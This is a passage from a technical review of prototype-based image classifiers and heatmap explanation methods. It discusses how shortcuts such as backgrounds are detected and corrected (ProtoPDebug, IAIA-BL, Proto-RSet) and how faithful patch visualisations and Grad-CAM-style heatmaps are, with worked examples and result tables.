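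This is good evidence that the forgetting loss can suppress a known shortcut. The conditions were favourable, though, because a square of uniform colour looks nearly the same in every photograph, so one forbidden vector covers every copy. The researchers also supplied the three patches before training, so the experiment didn't test whether a person would find the squares. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned water, which the researchers had not forbidden.

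### Birds on other birds' backgrounds

In the second experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for shortcuts already in CUB. They pasted birds cut from the test photographs onto the backgrounds of other species. They then trained one ProtoPNet on birds alone and another on whole photographs, and selected the 20 species with the largest gap between the two networks on the altered images. After repeating the comparison within this group, they chose the five most affected species for correction.

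A new group of ten laypeople, recruited online, made the corrections in each round. They judged whether a highlighted patch covered some part of the bird or, in the form's wording, "exclusively (or very nearly so) the background". A patch counted as a shortcut if at least 80% of the group chose background. People took about six seconds per image, and their agreement was 96%.

In the first round, 19 of 97 patches counted as background, including branches and sky. After retraining, the network mostly stopped matching these, but a prototype for one species now matched the sea. The count fell to 6 of 74 patches in the second round and 3 of 78 in the third. The process stopped there because a prototype needed to pass only on its best-matching image, so the final network still had some background matches.

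The table gives the results on the test set. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of a species that are right) with recall (the share of its photographs that the network finds), and a perfect score is 1. Each species has two prototypes, and the last two columns show how much of each one's strongest activation falls on the bird.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | On the bird before | On the bird after |
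|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The flycatcher and the violetear, a hummingbird, account for about four fifths of the improvement in F1. Both had a prototype that lay largely on the background, so a shortcut is a plausible explanation for their poor scores. The correction also moved the seaside sparrow's prototypes onto the bird, which made its heatmaps more sensible, but its F1 barely changed.

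The size of the gain also seems to vary between runs. In the first preprint, Bontempelli and colleagues reported an average F1 of 0.62 after correction, up from the same 0.56, and the result for the cliff swallow got slightly worse. The corrected species were the ones that background had harmed most, so correcting all 200 would probably raise the average by less.

### Chest X-rays

The third experiment was about recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training set had 250 scans of patients with the disease and 7,390 scans without any pathology, from two public collections. One, ChestX-ray14, dates from 2017, so every positive scan must have come from the other. Anything that distinguishes the collections, such as text printed on the scan or the patient's position, therefore helps to predict the diagnosis. The test scans came from two other collections, where such clues should be less useful.

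The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious shortcuts, such as regions outside the body or on the arms. F1 rose from 0.26 for the uncorrected ProtoPNet to 0.54 in the fourth round. In the last two rounds, F1 was 0.55 and 0.54 with the remembering loss, compared with 0.44 and 0.40 without it.

The correction doubled the F1 score, but from a starting point about as low as a trivial classifier's. The test set contains 597 positive and 1,147 negative scans. If F1 is the average over the two classes, as in the experiment with coloured squares, calling every scan positive would score about 0.26, and the uncorrected network did predict the disease too often. Tossing a coin would score about 0.49. If F1 covers only the positive class, calling every scan positive would score 0.51. In either case, the corrected classifier is only slightly better than a trivial one.

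The experiment shows that feedback can move prototypes away from arms and image borders, but it does not show that the network then learned to recognise the disease. Bontempelli and colleagues call the medical evaluation preliminary and say a domain expert could give more detailed feedback about the lungs.

### Masks drawn by a radiologist

IAIA-BL, which did worse than ProtoPDebug in the experiment with coloured squares, was developed for mammography. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) wanted to classify the edges of breast lesions as clearly defined, indistinct or spiculated (with thin spikes radiating from the lesion). They first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet, which had high accuracy on validation images but used regions with no medical relevance.

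Their remedy was to have a radiologist mark the relevant part of some images. In the resulting mask $m_i$, relevant pixels are 0 and all others are 1. If $S_p(x_i)$ is the similarity map of prototype $p$ for image $x_i$, and $\mathrm{Up}$ enlarges it to the size of the image, the added loss over the annotated images $D'$ is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{fine}}=\sum_{i\in D'}\Big(\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert m_i\odot \mathrm{Up}(S_p(x_i))\rVert+\sum_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert S_p(x_i)\rVert\Big)$$

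The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the map pixel by pixel. The first inner sum penalises a prototype of the correct class for matching anything outside the marked region. The second penalises prototypes of other classes for matching anything at all.

Detailed masks for 30 images were enough, although the loss also used boxes, which radiologists had drawn around every lesion in the dataset of 1,136 images. Barnett and colleagues then measured where the top 5% of pixels activated by each prototype fell. The share inside the lesion area was 94%, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet, and the share on the specific part of the edge that the radiologist had marked was 41%, compared with 24%. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), a later version that works at several scales, still describes precise localisation as a weakness of prototype models, which often reason about a large area when only a small part is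 relevant.

The heatmaps improved greatly, but the training penalised almost exactly what the measure counts. There is less evidence that the network became a better classifier. On the 78 test images, its AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.951, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for an ordinary network. The confidence intervals overlap widely. Barnett and colleagues had also replaced ProtoPNet's maximum with an average over the nine best cells, and they attribute much of the improvement to that change. The test images came from the same hospital system as the training images, so relying on a shortcut would probably not have reduced accuracy.

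A mask describes only one image, and in medicine an expert has to draw it, whereas a forbidden patch applies to every image in which something similar appears. Laypeople could judge patches of birds in seconds. At six seconds each, one person would need about 25 minutes for the 249 patches from the five species, or roughly 17 hours for all 200 species at the same rate. However, the code that Bontempelli and colleagues published also requires someone to crop the marked patches by hand.

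Masks penalise everything outside the relevant region, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, whereas ProtoPDebug needs another round whenever a new shortcut appears. The experiment with coloured squares could not show this advantage. For a hospital that doesn't know what distinguishes its scanners, a small set of expert masks may be the better choice. But masks also keep the classifier from using helpful evidence in the surroundings.

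### What a person can tell from a patch

ProtoPDebug assumes that people can recognise a shortcut when they see one. The 96% agreement is weaker support for this than it appears, because participants only said whether a patch lay on the bird, and the experiment treated that as the same as judging whether the patch misled the classifier.

A background prototype can be harmless, for instance if its weight is close to zero, and it can even be useful. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of snow, which is good evidence for the class "winter" but irrelevant to the class "wolf". Their lists of forbidden patches can therefore be specific to a class, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on each list. If the participants had seen the blank paper above a handwritten 4, they would have called it background too, and forbidding it could have removed the evidence that separates a 4 from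 a 9.

The opposite error is also possible, because a shortcut inside the object looks like a legitimate part. A layperson would be unlikely to spot one in a lung X-ray. The highlighted region may also be in the wrong place, and then even a careful viewer would be judging the wrong pixels.

Combining the patch with a test of its effect would be safer. Bontempelli and colleagues tested whole species this way by swapping the backgrounds, which is why the results for the flycatcher and the violetear are convincing, but they didn't test individual prototypes before deciding what to forget.

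### Correcting prototypes without retraining them

A patch can also be hard to judge because the prototype matches several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split such prototypes. In its user study, participants first said whether a prototype was inconsistent. If they thought so, they sorted its patches into two concepts, and the software made a prototype for each. They then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the original. Splitting would suit a prototype that matches both feet and branches, since forgetting it entirely would also discard the feet.

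Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) object in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* that retraining is slow and may not fix the problem. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the feature extractor and prototypes fixed and looks for other last-layer weights that work almost as well. They approximate the loss near the best weights $w^*$ by a quadratic function, so the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid. To remove prototype $j$, Proto-RSet looks for a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$.

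If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $w^*$, the smallest increase in loss from removing the prototype is, under this approximation,

$$\Delta_j=\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}$$

The prototype can be removed if $\Delta_j$ is within the allowed increase. The denominator is large when other prototypes can compensate for its removal. In one example, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415. If no acceptable weights exist, the software reports that the prototype is necessary.

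Donnelly and colleagues computed the set of weights in less than 20 minutes for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and feature extractor they tried. When they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network, Proto-RSet kept its test accuracy while ProtoPDebug lost some. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the remaining last-layer weights also preserved accuracy. This suggests that there is less reason to avoid simple deletion in ordinary networks than in one with two prototypes per species and a perfect shortcut. But this experiment removed random prototypes, and a strong shortcut is harder to remove.

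Proto-RSet's guarantee also applies to the training set, where the shortcut works. If a network depends heavily on the sea behind an albatross, removing that prototype may raise the training loss beyond the limit, and the software will report the prototype as essential. This shows how much the model relies on the sea, but it is not a reason to keep the prototype. The software can then add candidate prototypes from random patches of the training images and try again, but some of these will also show background, so a person will have to check them.

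## When the drawing method puts the evidence in the wrong place

Corrections like those in ProtoPDebug depend on the software highlighting the right pixels. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested whether it does so for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree sends each image down a decision tree and checks at every fork whether one prototype is present. They wanted to know whether the background patches in these models' explanations come from the model itself or from the way the software cuts out the patches.

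### How far a grid cell reaches

ProtoTree's software enlarges the similarity map as ProtoPNet's does, but first sets every cell except the best match to zero. Both programs draw each cell of the 7 × 7 grid over a 32 × 32 pixel square of the 224-pixel photograph, although a far larger area of the image, called the cell's receptive field, can affect its value.

VGG19, one of the feature extractors in the study, has 16 layers of 3 × 3 filters in five groups, and a pooling layer after each group halves the grid. Each filter layer combines a cell with its neighbours on both sides, which widens the receptive field by twice the distance between cells. That distance is one pixel in the first group and 16 pixels in the last, whose four layers add 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 pixels. The filter and pooling layers together give a receptive field 268 pixels wide, wider than the photograph.

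The centre cell of the final grid can therefore depend on every pixel. A corner cell can depend on 150 × 150 pixels, or 45% of the photograph, because the rest of its receptive field lies beyond the edge. On average, each of the 49 cells can depend on 70% of the photograph, while its own square covers 2%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports the same average for VGG19 and describes it as the lowest among the evaluated networks.

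Suppose a bird fills the middle nine cells of the grid, from pixel 64 to pixel 160 in both directions, with leaves all around it. A prototype's best match is the cell in the second row and sixth column. That cell's square runs from pixel 160 to 192 across and from 32 to 64 down, so the software shows a patch of leaves. But the cell's receptive field runs from pixel 42 to the right edge and from the top edge to pixel 182, which includes the whole bird. The match could come from the leaves, the bird or both. The similarity map has only one number for the cell, so no method of enlarging the map can show which.

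*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* proposes drawing the receptive field instead of the square. ProtoPNet's published code computes this field but never uses it, as Xu-Darme and colleagues point out. With VGG19, the field would cover most of the photograph, so drawing it would be accurate but not much help. Pixels within the field also differ in how much they matter, so showing each pixel's influence would be more useful.

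### Tracing a match back to its pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tried two existing methods for this. SmoothGrads calculates how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the best cell's similarity score, averaged over noisy copies of the image. The researchers used ten copies and multiplied each pixel's average by the pixel's value. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) starts from the score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score at each layer among the inputs that produced it. For both methods, the researchers displayed the 2% of pixels with the highest results. These roughly 1,000 pixels cover about the area of one grid square but can lie anywhere in the receptive field.

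A more plausible picture would not prove much, so the researchers ran a deletion test. They blackened the pixels that a method ranked highest and measured the similarity score again at the same cell. If $i^*$ is the best cell in the original image $x$, and $x_a$ is the image after the top $a$% of pixels have turned black, the ratio is

$$\tau(a)=\frac{s_{i^*}(x_a)}{s_{i^*}(x)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the blackened pixels hardly mattered, and a ratio near 0 means the score depended on them. In one example, blackening the pixels chosen by enlargement had almost no effect. Blackening the 1% of the image chosen by SmoothGrads cut the score to about 15% of its original value, and PRP achieved the same drop with only 0.3%, or about 150 pixels.

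The table gives the average ratio as the deleted area grows from 0 to 2%. Lower values are better. In each pair, the first number is for prototypes in their training photographs and the second is for matching patches in test photographs. The last column is for pixels chosen at random.

| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, cropped birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
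| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, whole bird photographs | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Enlargement did worse than both alternatives in every row. For ProtoTree, it was barely better than choosing pixels at random, although these models classified about 83% of the test images correctly. The differences were small for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because cropping leaves less background to select by mistake.

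The random column shows that deletion is a crude test. Blacking out randomly chosen pixels lowered ProtoPNet's scores by a quarter or more in some cases. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the deleted area to 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on such damaged images. The same problem affects all the methods, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the individual values.

When the researchers extended the PRP test to 10% of the image, the score for ProtoPNet prototypes with ResNet50 fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was removed. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop required removing about 7%, or three and a half grid squares. A picture limited to the top 2% therefore leaves out much of the evidence in those two models.

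### How many patches miss the bird

CUB comes with an outline of the bird in every photograph, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could check how much of each patch lay on the bird. They called a patch irrelevant if the overlap was less than 5%. The study had no such outlines for the cars, so these results cover only birds. The first number in each pair is for prototypes and the second is for test patches.

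| Model | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

More than half of ProtoTree's test patches seem to show only background when drawn with the enlarged map, but almost none do with PRP. PRP also did much better in the deletion test, so it is reasonable to trust its patches and conclude that most of the apparent background use came from the drawing method.

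ProtoTree may still use the background. A patch that is 10% bird and 90% branches counts as relevant under this definition, and the 2% of pixels shown may leave out other background that mattered. In their main example, where the enlarged map suggests that the model compares tree branches, Xu-Darme and colleagues say that the model is "also taking the bird into account", which allows that it uses the branches too.

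In ProtoPNet with VGG19, a tenth of the prototypes and a sixth of the test patches miss the bird even when drawn with PRP, although the photographs are cropped to the bird. Using PRP removes only about a third of the irrelevant prototypes. The rest may be real background prototypes, and a developer would have good reason to investigate them.

ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet inherited ProtoPNet's code, including the enlargement step. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore expect these models to have the same problem, though they didn't test this. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adds that PIP-Net used the same step. That paper uses PRP for its own pictures, partly because of these findings. Elhadri and colleagues still listed inaccurate visualisation among the field's open problems in 2025.

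### Changing the pixels outside the box

Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that a picture marked as important, whereas Sacha and colleagues altered only those marked as unimportant. If the highlighted box contains everything the prototype responds to, changing pixels outside it should not affect the match.

For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. They then searched for the change to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match most, in 40 small steps and with a cap on the total change. Their benchmark has four measures:

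- Location change is one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the relative drop in the prototype's best match.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now match more strongly than this one.
- Accuracy change is the drop in the share of correct classifications.

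All four would be zero for a perfectly placed box. The table shows results on CUB with a ResNet34 feature extractor, averaged over three training runs. "Adjusted" means the best version of each model with the remedy that Sacha and colleagues propose.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
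| ProtoPNet, adjusted | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, adjusted | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, adjusted | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, adjusted | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

In the standard ProtoPNet, changes outside the box reduced the match inside it by almost a quarter. With VGG16, which has smaller receptive fields, the drop was only 7.0%. TesNet was also much more stable. It projects each cell vector onto the prototype, while ProtoPNet measures the distance between them. Sacha and colleagues think this explains TesNet's stability, because removing its special training terms had little effect on the results.

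These figures describe a worst case because the search looks for the most damaging noise. Real leaves or water would seldom have such an effect. A large activation change therefore shows that pixels outside the box can influence the match, but not how much they contributed in the original photograph. PRP estimates that contribution, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

The remedy changes the model so that the simple box becomes more accurate. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, once as it is and once with everything outside the active region of a randomly chosen prototype masked. An extra loss term penalises the difference between the two similarity maps $s$ and $\bar s$:

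$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=\lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2$$

Sacha and colleagues combined this with masking augmentation, which covers up to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images, so the network has to recognise a part even when much of the area around it is missing.

For ProtoPNet on birds, augmentation alone accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raising ordinary accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, augmentation alone had no effect (28.3%, compared with 28.4% for the standard model), but combining it with the extra loss reduced the change to 1.3%. The extra loss requires a second pass that lengthens training by about 40%, so it makes sense to try augmentation first and measure again. Neither technique helped ProtoPool much.

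A better score on this benchmark doesn't mean that the model relies less on the background. A prototype that responds only to seawater would get a perfect score if the box lay on the water, and its heatmap would then be good evidence of a shortcut.

### Class activation maps over regions the network cannot use

Heatmaps for ordinary classifiers also enlarge a coarse grid, and many of them have an additional fault. CAM's single weight per feature is correct for the networks it was designed for, which average each feature over all positions. Grad-CAM, a popular extension, also applies to networks that treat positions differently. It still gives each feature a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over the $N$ positions:

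$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(i)},\qquad G_c(i)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k\,a_k(i)\Big)$$

A small invented network shows how Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place. The network has one feature and two positions, top and bottom. The feature's strength is 2 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the class score is the value at the top alone. The score's gradient is therefore 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature's strength at each position by the average gradient, 0.5, which gives 1 at the top and 1.5 at the bottom. The heatmap is brightest at the bottom, which has no effect on the score.

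Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove a general result of this kind for a small untrained network. It has one layer of $V$ filters, a pooling layer and one linear layer, and all the weights connected to the lower half of the pooled grid are zero. The other weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the grid measures $h\times w$ before pooling and $h'\times w'$ afterwards, and $m_i$ is the image patch at position $i$, then for more than 20 filters

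$$\mathbb{E}[G_c(i)]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_i\rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that cannot affect the score. But the theorem holds only on average, and a particular random network may well leave a given spot dark. Before Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, the value at each position is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average is positive only because of that replacement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis covers only the start of training and a single linear layer.

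Their experiment with a trained network is more convincing. They modified VGG16 so that its last grid had 14 × 14 cells, and permanently cut the connections from the bottom nine rows to the classifier. Only the top five rows, which a heatmap draws over the top 80 pixels of the image, could still contribute. The receptive fields of those rows extend down to pixel 170, so only the bottom 54 pixels, or 24% of the image, had no influence. The network still put the right class among its five best guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the cut.

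The researchers then made 200 images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip at the bottom. Half were composites of two photographs, and half came from an image generator. To score each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values within the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image. A uniform heatmap would score about 49 out of 100.

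Every method should have scored zero on the composites. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7, and most of its variants scored between 20 and 29. EigenCAM scored 51.7, no better than a uniform heatmap. The 2025 update, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, adds a score of 32.7 for Opti-CAM. The generated images gave similar results.

### Giving each position its own weight

HiResCAM was the only method in these tests that scored exactly zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix the problem by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each feature value by the gradient at its own position:

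$$H_c(i)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(i)}\,a_k(i)$$

In the invented network with two positions, this gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, and the values add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin prove that the values also add up to the class score, apart from a constant, in any network that ends in one fully connected layer after the last convolution. They do not prove this for networks with several layers at the end.

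Many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average over positions before a single final layer. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM matters when the final layers treat positions differently.

HiResCAM still enlarges a coarse grid. In the modified VGG16, its colours can cover little more than the top 80 rows of pixels, although the network uses pixels down to row 170. HiResCAM assigns the evidence to the right cells, but those cells may depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, as in the example of the bird and the leaves.

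In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced a broader test called DiFull, which also uses regions that cannot affect the score. They arrange four images in a 2 × 2 grid but pass each through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classifier. The score for the top-left image cannot depend on the other three, so any heatmap colour on those three is wrong. The bottom-right image belongs to the same class as the top-left one, so the test also detects methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the network used it.

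Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, did not have this problem, and methods based on gradients at the input were nearly perfect. Covering small areas of the image in turn and measuring the change in the score also worked well. RISE, which covers random areas, performed poorly because it assigns the same importance to every pixel that stays visible together with the important ones.

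Passing DiFull is only a minimum requirement. The gradient methods pass easily because the gradient for a disconnected image is zero. But when all four images could affect the score, heatmaps these methods computed at the input were almost as likely to place colour outside the right image as inside it. Rao and colleagues also note that the test does not measure whether the colour is in the right place within an image. It would detect a heatmap that highlights an unused photograph of a bird, but not one that highlights the leaves beside a bird when the network used the bird's head.

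### When the light on the background is real

If a network recognises boats by the water, a faithful heatmap must highlight the water. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to measure a heatmap method's quality. Their own results support this. On a standard set of photographs with a ResNet34 variant, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the objects was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM, although only HiResCAM matched the network's calculation exactly. Crowdworkers also found Grad-CAM's heatmaps more focused on the object for most classes.

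Overlap between a heatmap and the bird's outline tells us about the model only once there is independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Xu-Darme and colleagues worked in roughly this order, running the deletion test before using the bird outlines. Their result for ProtoTree is therefore evidence against the charge that the model mostly compares branches, which a tidier picture alone would not be. The deletion test supports the heatmap's faithfulness but does not prove it.

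A corrected heatmap can also reveal background use that the original missed. Draelos and Carin show a photograph where Grad-CAM highlights only the plant for the class "potted plant", while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the image also raised the score. A developer who trusted the Grad-CAM heatmap would have seen no reason to check the background.

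## Counting how many learned parts lie on the background

Once a heatmap method has passed a faithfulness test, researchers can use it to compare whole models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet with ProtoPool and PIP-Net, two models that share prototypes between classes. The researchers used PRP to visualize the prototypes and compared the heatmaps with the outlines of the birds in CUB. ProtoPool and PIP-Net highlighted more background than ProtoPNet. The researchers think this is because many species appear against the same backgrounds.

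### From a heatmap to a percentage

For each test photograph, the researchers took the five prototypes with the strongest match, because a user would see only a few in an explanation. For each prototype, they kept the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance. Call this highlighted region $v$ and the bird's foreground mask $m$. Object Overlap is the share of the bird that the region covers. Background Overlap measures how much of the region lies outside the bird, which is easiest to read as a share of the region:

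$$\text{Object Overlap}=\frac{|v\cap m|}{|m|},\qquad \text{Background Overlap}=\frac{|v\setminus m|}{|v|}$$

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, 2,000 of them on the bird. The highlighted region then has 500 pixels. If 200 lie on the bird and 300 on leaves, Object Overlap is 200/2,000 = 10% and Background Overlap is 300/500 = 60%. That 60% is lower than the 80% a randomly placed region would average, since 80% of the photograph is background. Cropping the photographs more tightly would lower Background Overlap without any change in the model.

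The study treats a low Object Overlap as good because a prototype should represent one part of the bird, not the whole animal. But a prototype that lies entirely on leaves has an Object Overlap of zero, the best possible value, so the measure means little without Background Overlap. The 5% crop also limits how high Object Overlap can be. In the example, the crop's 500 pixels can cover at most a quarter of the bird. The reported average of about one tenth therefore depends partly on the crop and the size of the birds.

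The inside-outside relevance difference (IORD) compares the strength of the heatmap on and off the bird:

$$\mathrm{IORD}=\text{mean relevance inside the mask}-\text{mean relevance outside it}$$

A positive value means the heatmap is stronger on the bird. The fourth measure, consistency, uses CUB's annotations of parts such as the beak and the wing. It is high if a prototype's highlighted region falls on the same part across photographs. The researchers adapted it from a score by Huang and colleagues.

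### ProtoPool highlights the most background

The researchers trained each model four times and plotted the averages in a radar chart without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps between models. ProtoPool had the highest Background Overlap and ProtoPNet the lowest. Consistency was low for every model, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. Most prototypes seem to cover different parts of the bird in different photographs.

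IORD was nearly the same for all the models, which seems to contradict the differences in Background Overlap. The researchers think the likely cause is the crop, which keeps only the strongest 5% of pixels, all with similar values. In the example, if each of the 500 highlighted pixels has a relevance of 0.8, the highlighted pixels average 0.8 on both the bird and the leaves, and the difference is zero. It would still be zero if 450 of the 500 pixels lay on leaves. If the averages instead covered the whole bird and the whole background, with zeros for the pixels that the crop removed, the two cases would give 0.05 and −0.025, a gap small enough to miss in a chart. Background Overlap is the more informative measure here.

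ProtoPNet's automatic pruning, which targets prototypes that match several classes, barely changed the overlap measures. The table shows its effect on the other datasets. Cars196 contains photographs of 196 car models, NICO contains animals in varied surroundings, and on AWA2 the model has to recognise attributes such as stripes. Prototype counts are averages over the four runs.

| Dataset | Prototypes before | Prototypes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
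|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars196 | 1,960 | 1,785.5 | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| NICO | 50 | 50 | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| AWA2 | 490 | 467.75 | 43.9% | 40.6% |

Pruning removed 9% of the prototypes for cars, fewer than 5% for AWA2 and none for NICO. The researchers conclude that pruning hurts accuracy, but the drops are smaller than the variation between runs.

They also noticed that a smaller share of the last layer's weights were zero after pruning. They infer that the deleted prototypes were linked to fewer classes than the remaining ones, the opposite of what the rule should achieve. This inference is weak because the share also fell on NICO, from 60% to 55%, although pruning deleted nothing there. The drop on NICO must have another cause, perhaps further training of the last layer.

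The safer conclusion is that pruning left most of the background in the prototypes that users would see. Chen and colleagues reported clearer benefits from pruning, but their networks were also more accurate. The newer study halved the length of the prototype vectors to make training more stable, and its ProtoPNet accuracies on birds and cars are 5–10% below the original ones.

### Do shared prototypes attract background?

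In ProtoPNet, each prototype belongs to one class. ProtoPool gives each class a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns each slot one prototype from a common pool. Several classes can use the same prototype. PIP-Net uses each feature in the network's final grid as a prototype, with no separate prototype vectors, and any class can give that feature a positive weight.

The researchers argue that background suits sharing because it recurs across classes. This is plausible for ProtoPool. ProtoPNet's separation cost penalises one species' sky prototype when the same sky appears behind another species. ProtoPool has a similar cost, but it should not apply between two species that share the sky prototype.

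PIP-Net's background prototypes have another possible explanation, which doesn't involve sharing. The first stage of training uses no class labels. It rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype, which is possible for leaves as well as feathers. The similarities to all prototypes must also add up to 1 in each cell, so a cell that shows only sky has to match something. This favors learning a sky prototype even if no class needs one.

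ProtoPool's result is surprising because its designers tried to suppress background. Its activation for a prototype is the highest similarity in the image minus the average similarity:

$$g=\max_i a(i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a(i)$$

Here $a(i)$ is the similarity in cell $i$ and $N$ is the number of cells. Suppose a sky prototype has a similarity of 5 in 30 of the 49 cells and zero elsewhere. Its average is 3.06, so its activation is only 1.94. A head prototype with a similarity of 5 in two cells has an activation of 4.80, but a branch prototype with the same similarity in three cells still has 4.69. The formula lowers the activation of prototypes that match large, uniform backgrounds but barely affects those that match small pieces of background.

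The study's other measurements suggest that ProtoPool's prototypes for birds were poor. The researchers made slight changes to the whole photograph, including its brightness, noise and sharpness, and recorded how far each prototype's best match moved on the 7 × 7 grid. The average shift was 2.64 cells for ProtoPool, compared with 1.20 for ProtoPNet and 0.05 for PIP-Net. A prototype whose best match moves this easily will often end up on the background because the background takes up so much of the photograph.

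ProtoPool's five strongest prototypes also tend to match in nearly the same place. Their best-matching cells were 0.71 cells apart on average, compared with 1.95 for ProtoPNet and 3.99 for PIP-Net. One patch of leaves could therefore raise the overlap of all five.

The other datasets provide weak evidence against sharing as the main cause, based on a few example images and not a measurement. In the images from NICO and AWA2, ProtoPool's prototypes were about as well placed on the animals as ProtoPNet's, while PIP-Net highlighted more background than it did on birds. If sharing were the main cause, ProtoPool and PIP-Net should have changed in the same direction.

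A proper test would train the same architecture with and without sharing prototypes between classes. The study's three models also differ in their loss functions, similarity formulas and number of prototypes, so any of these could explain the ranking. The researchers know of no model that works like PIP-Net but ties each prototype to one class.

Even if sharing prototypes attracts background, that would not make ProtoPNet safer. A prototype of sky shared between species does little to tell them apart, whereas background tied to a single species is a good shortcut for identifying it. A model could therefore have a lower Background Overlap and still depend more on the background it uses.

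### How much the percentage depends on the measurement

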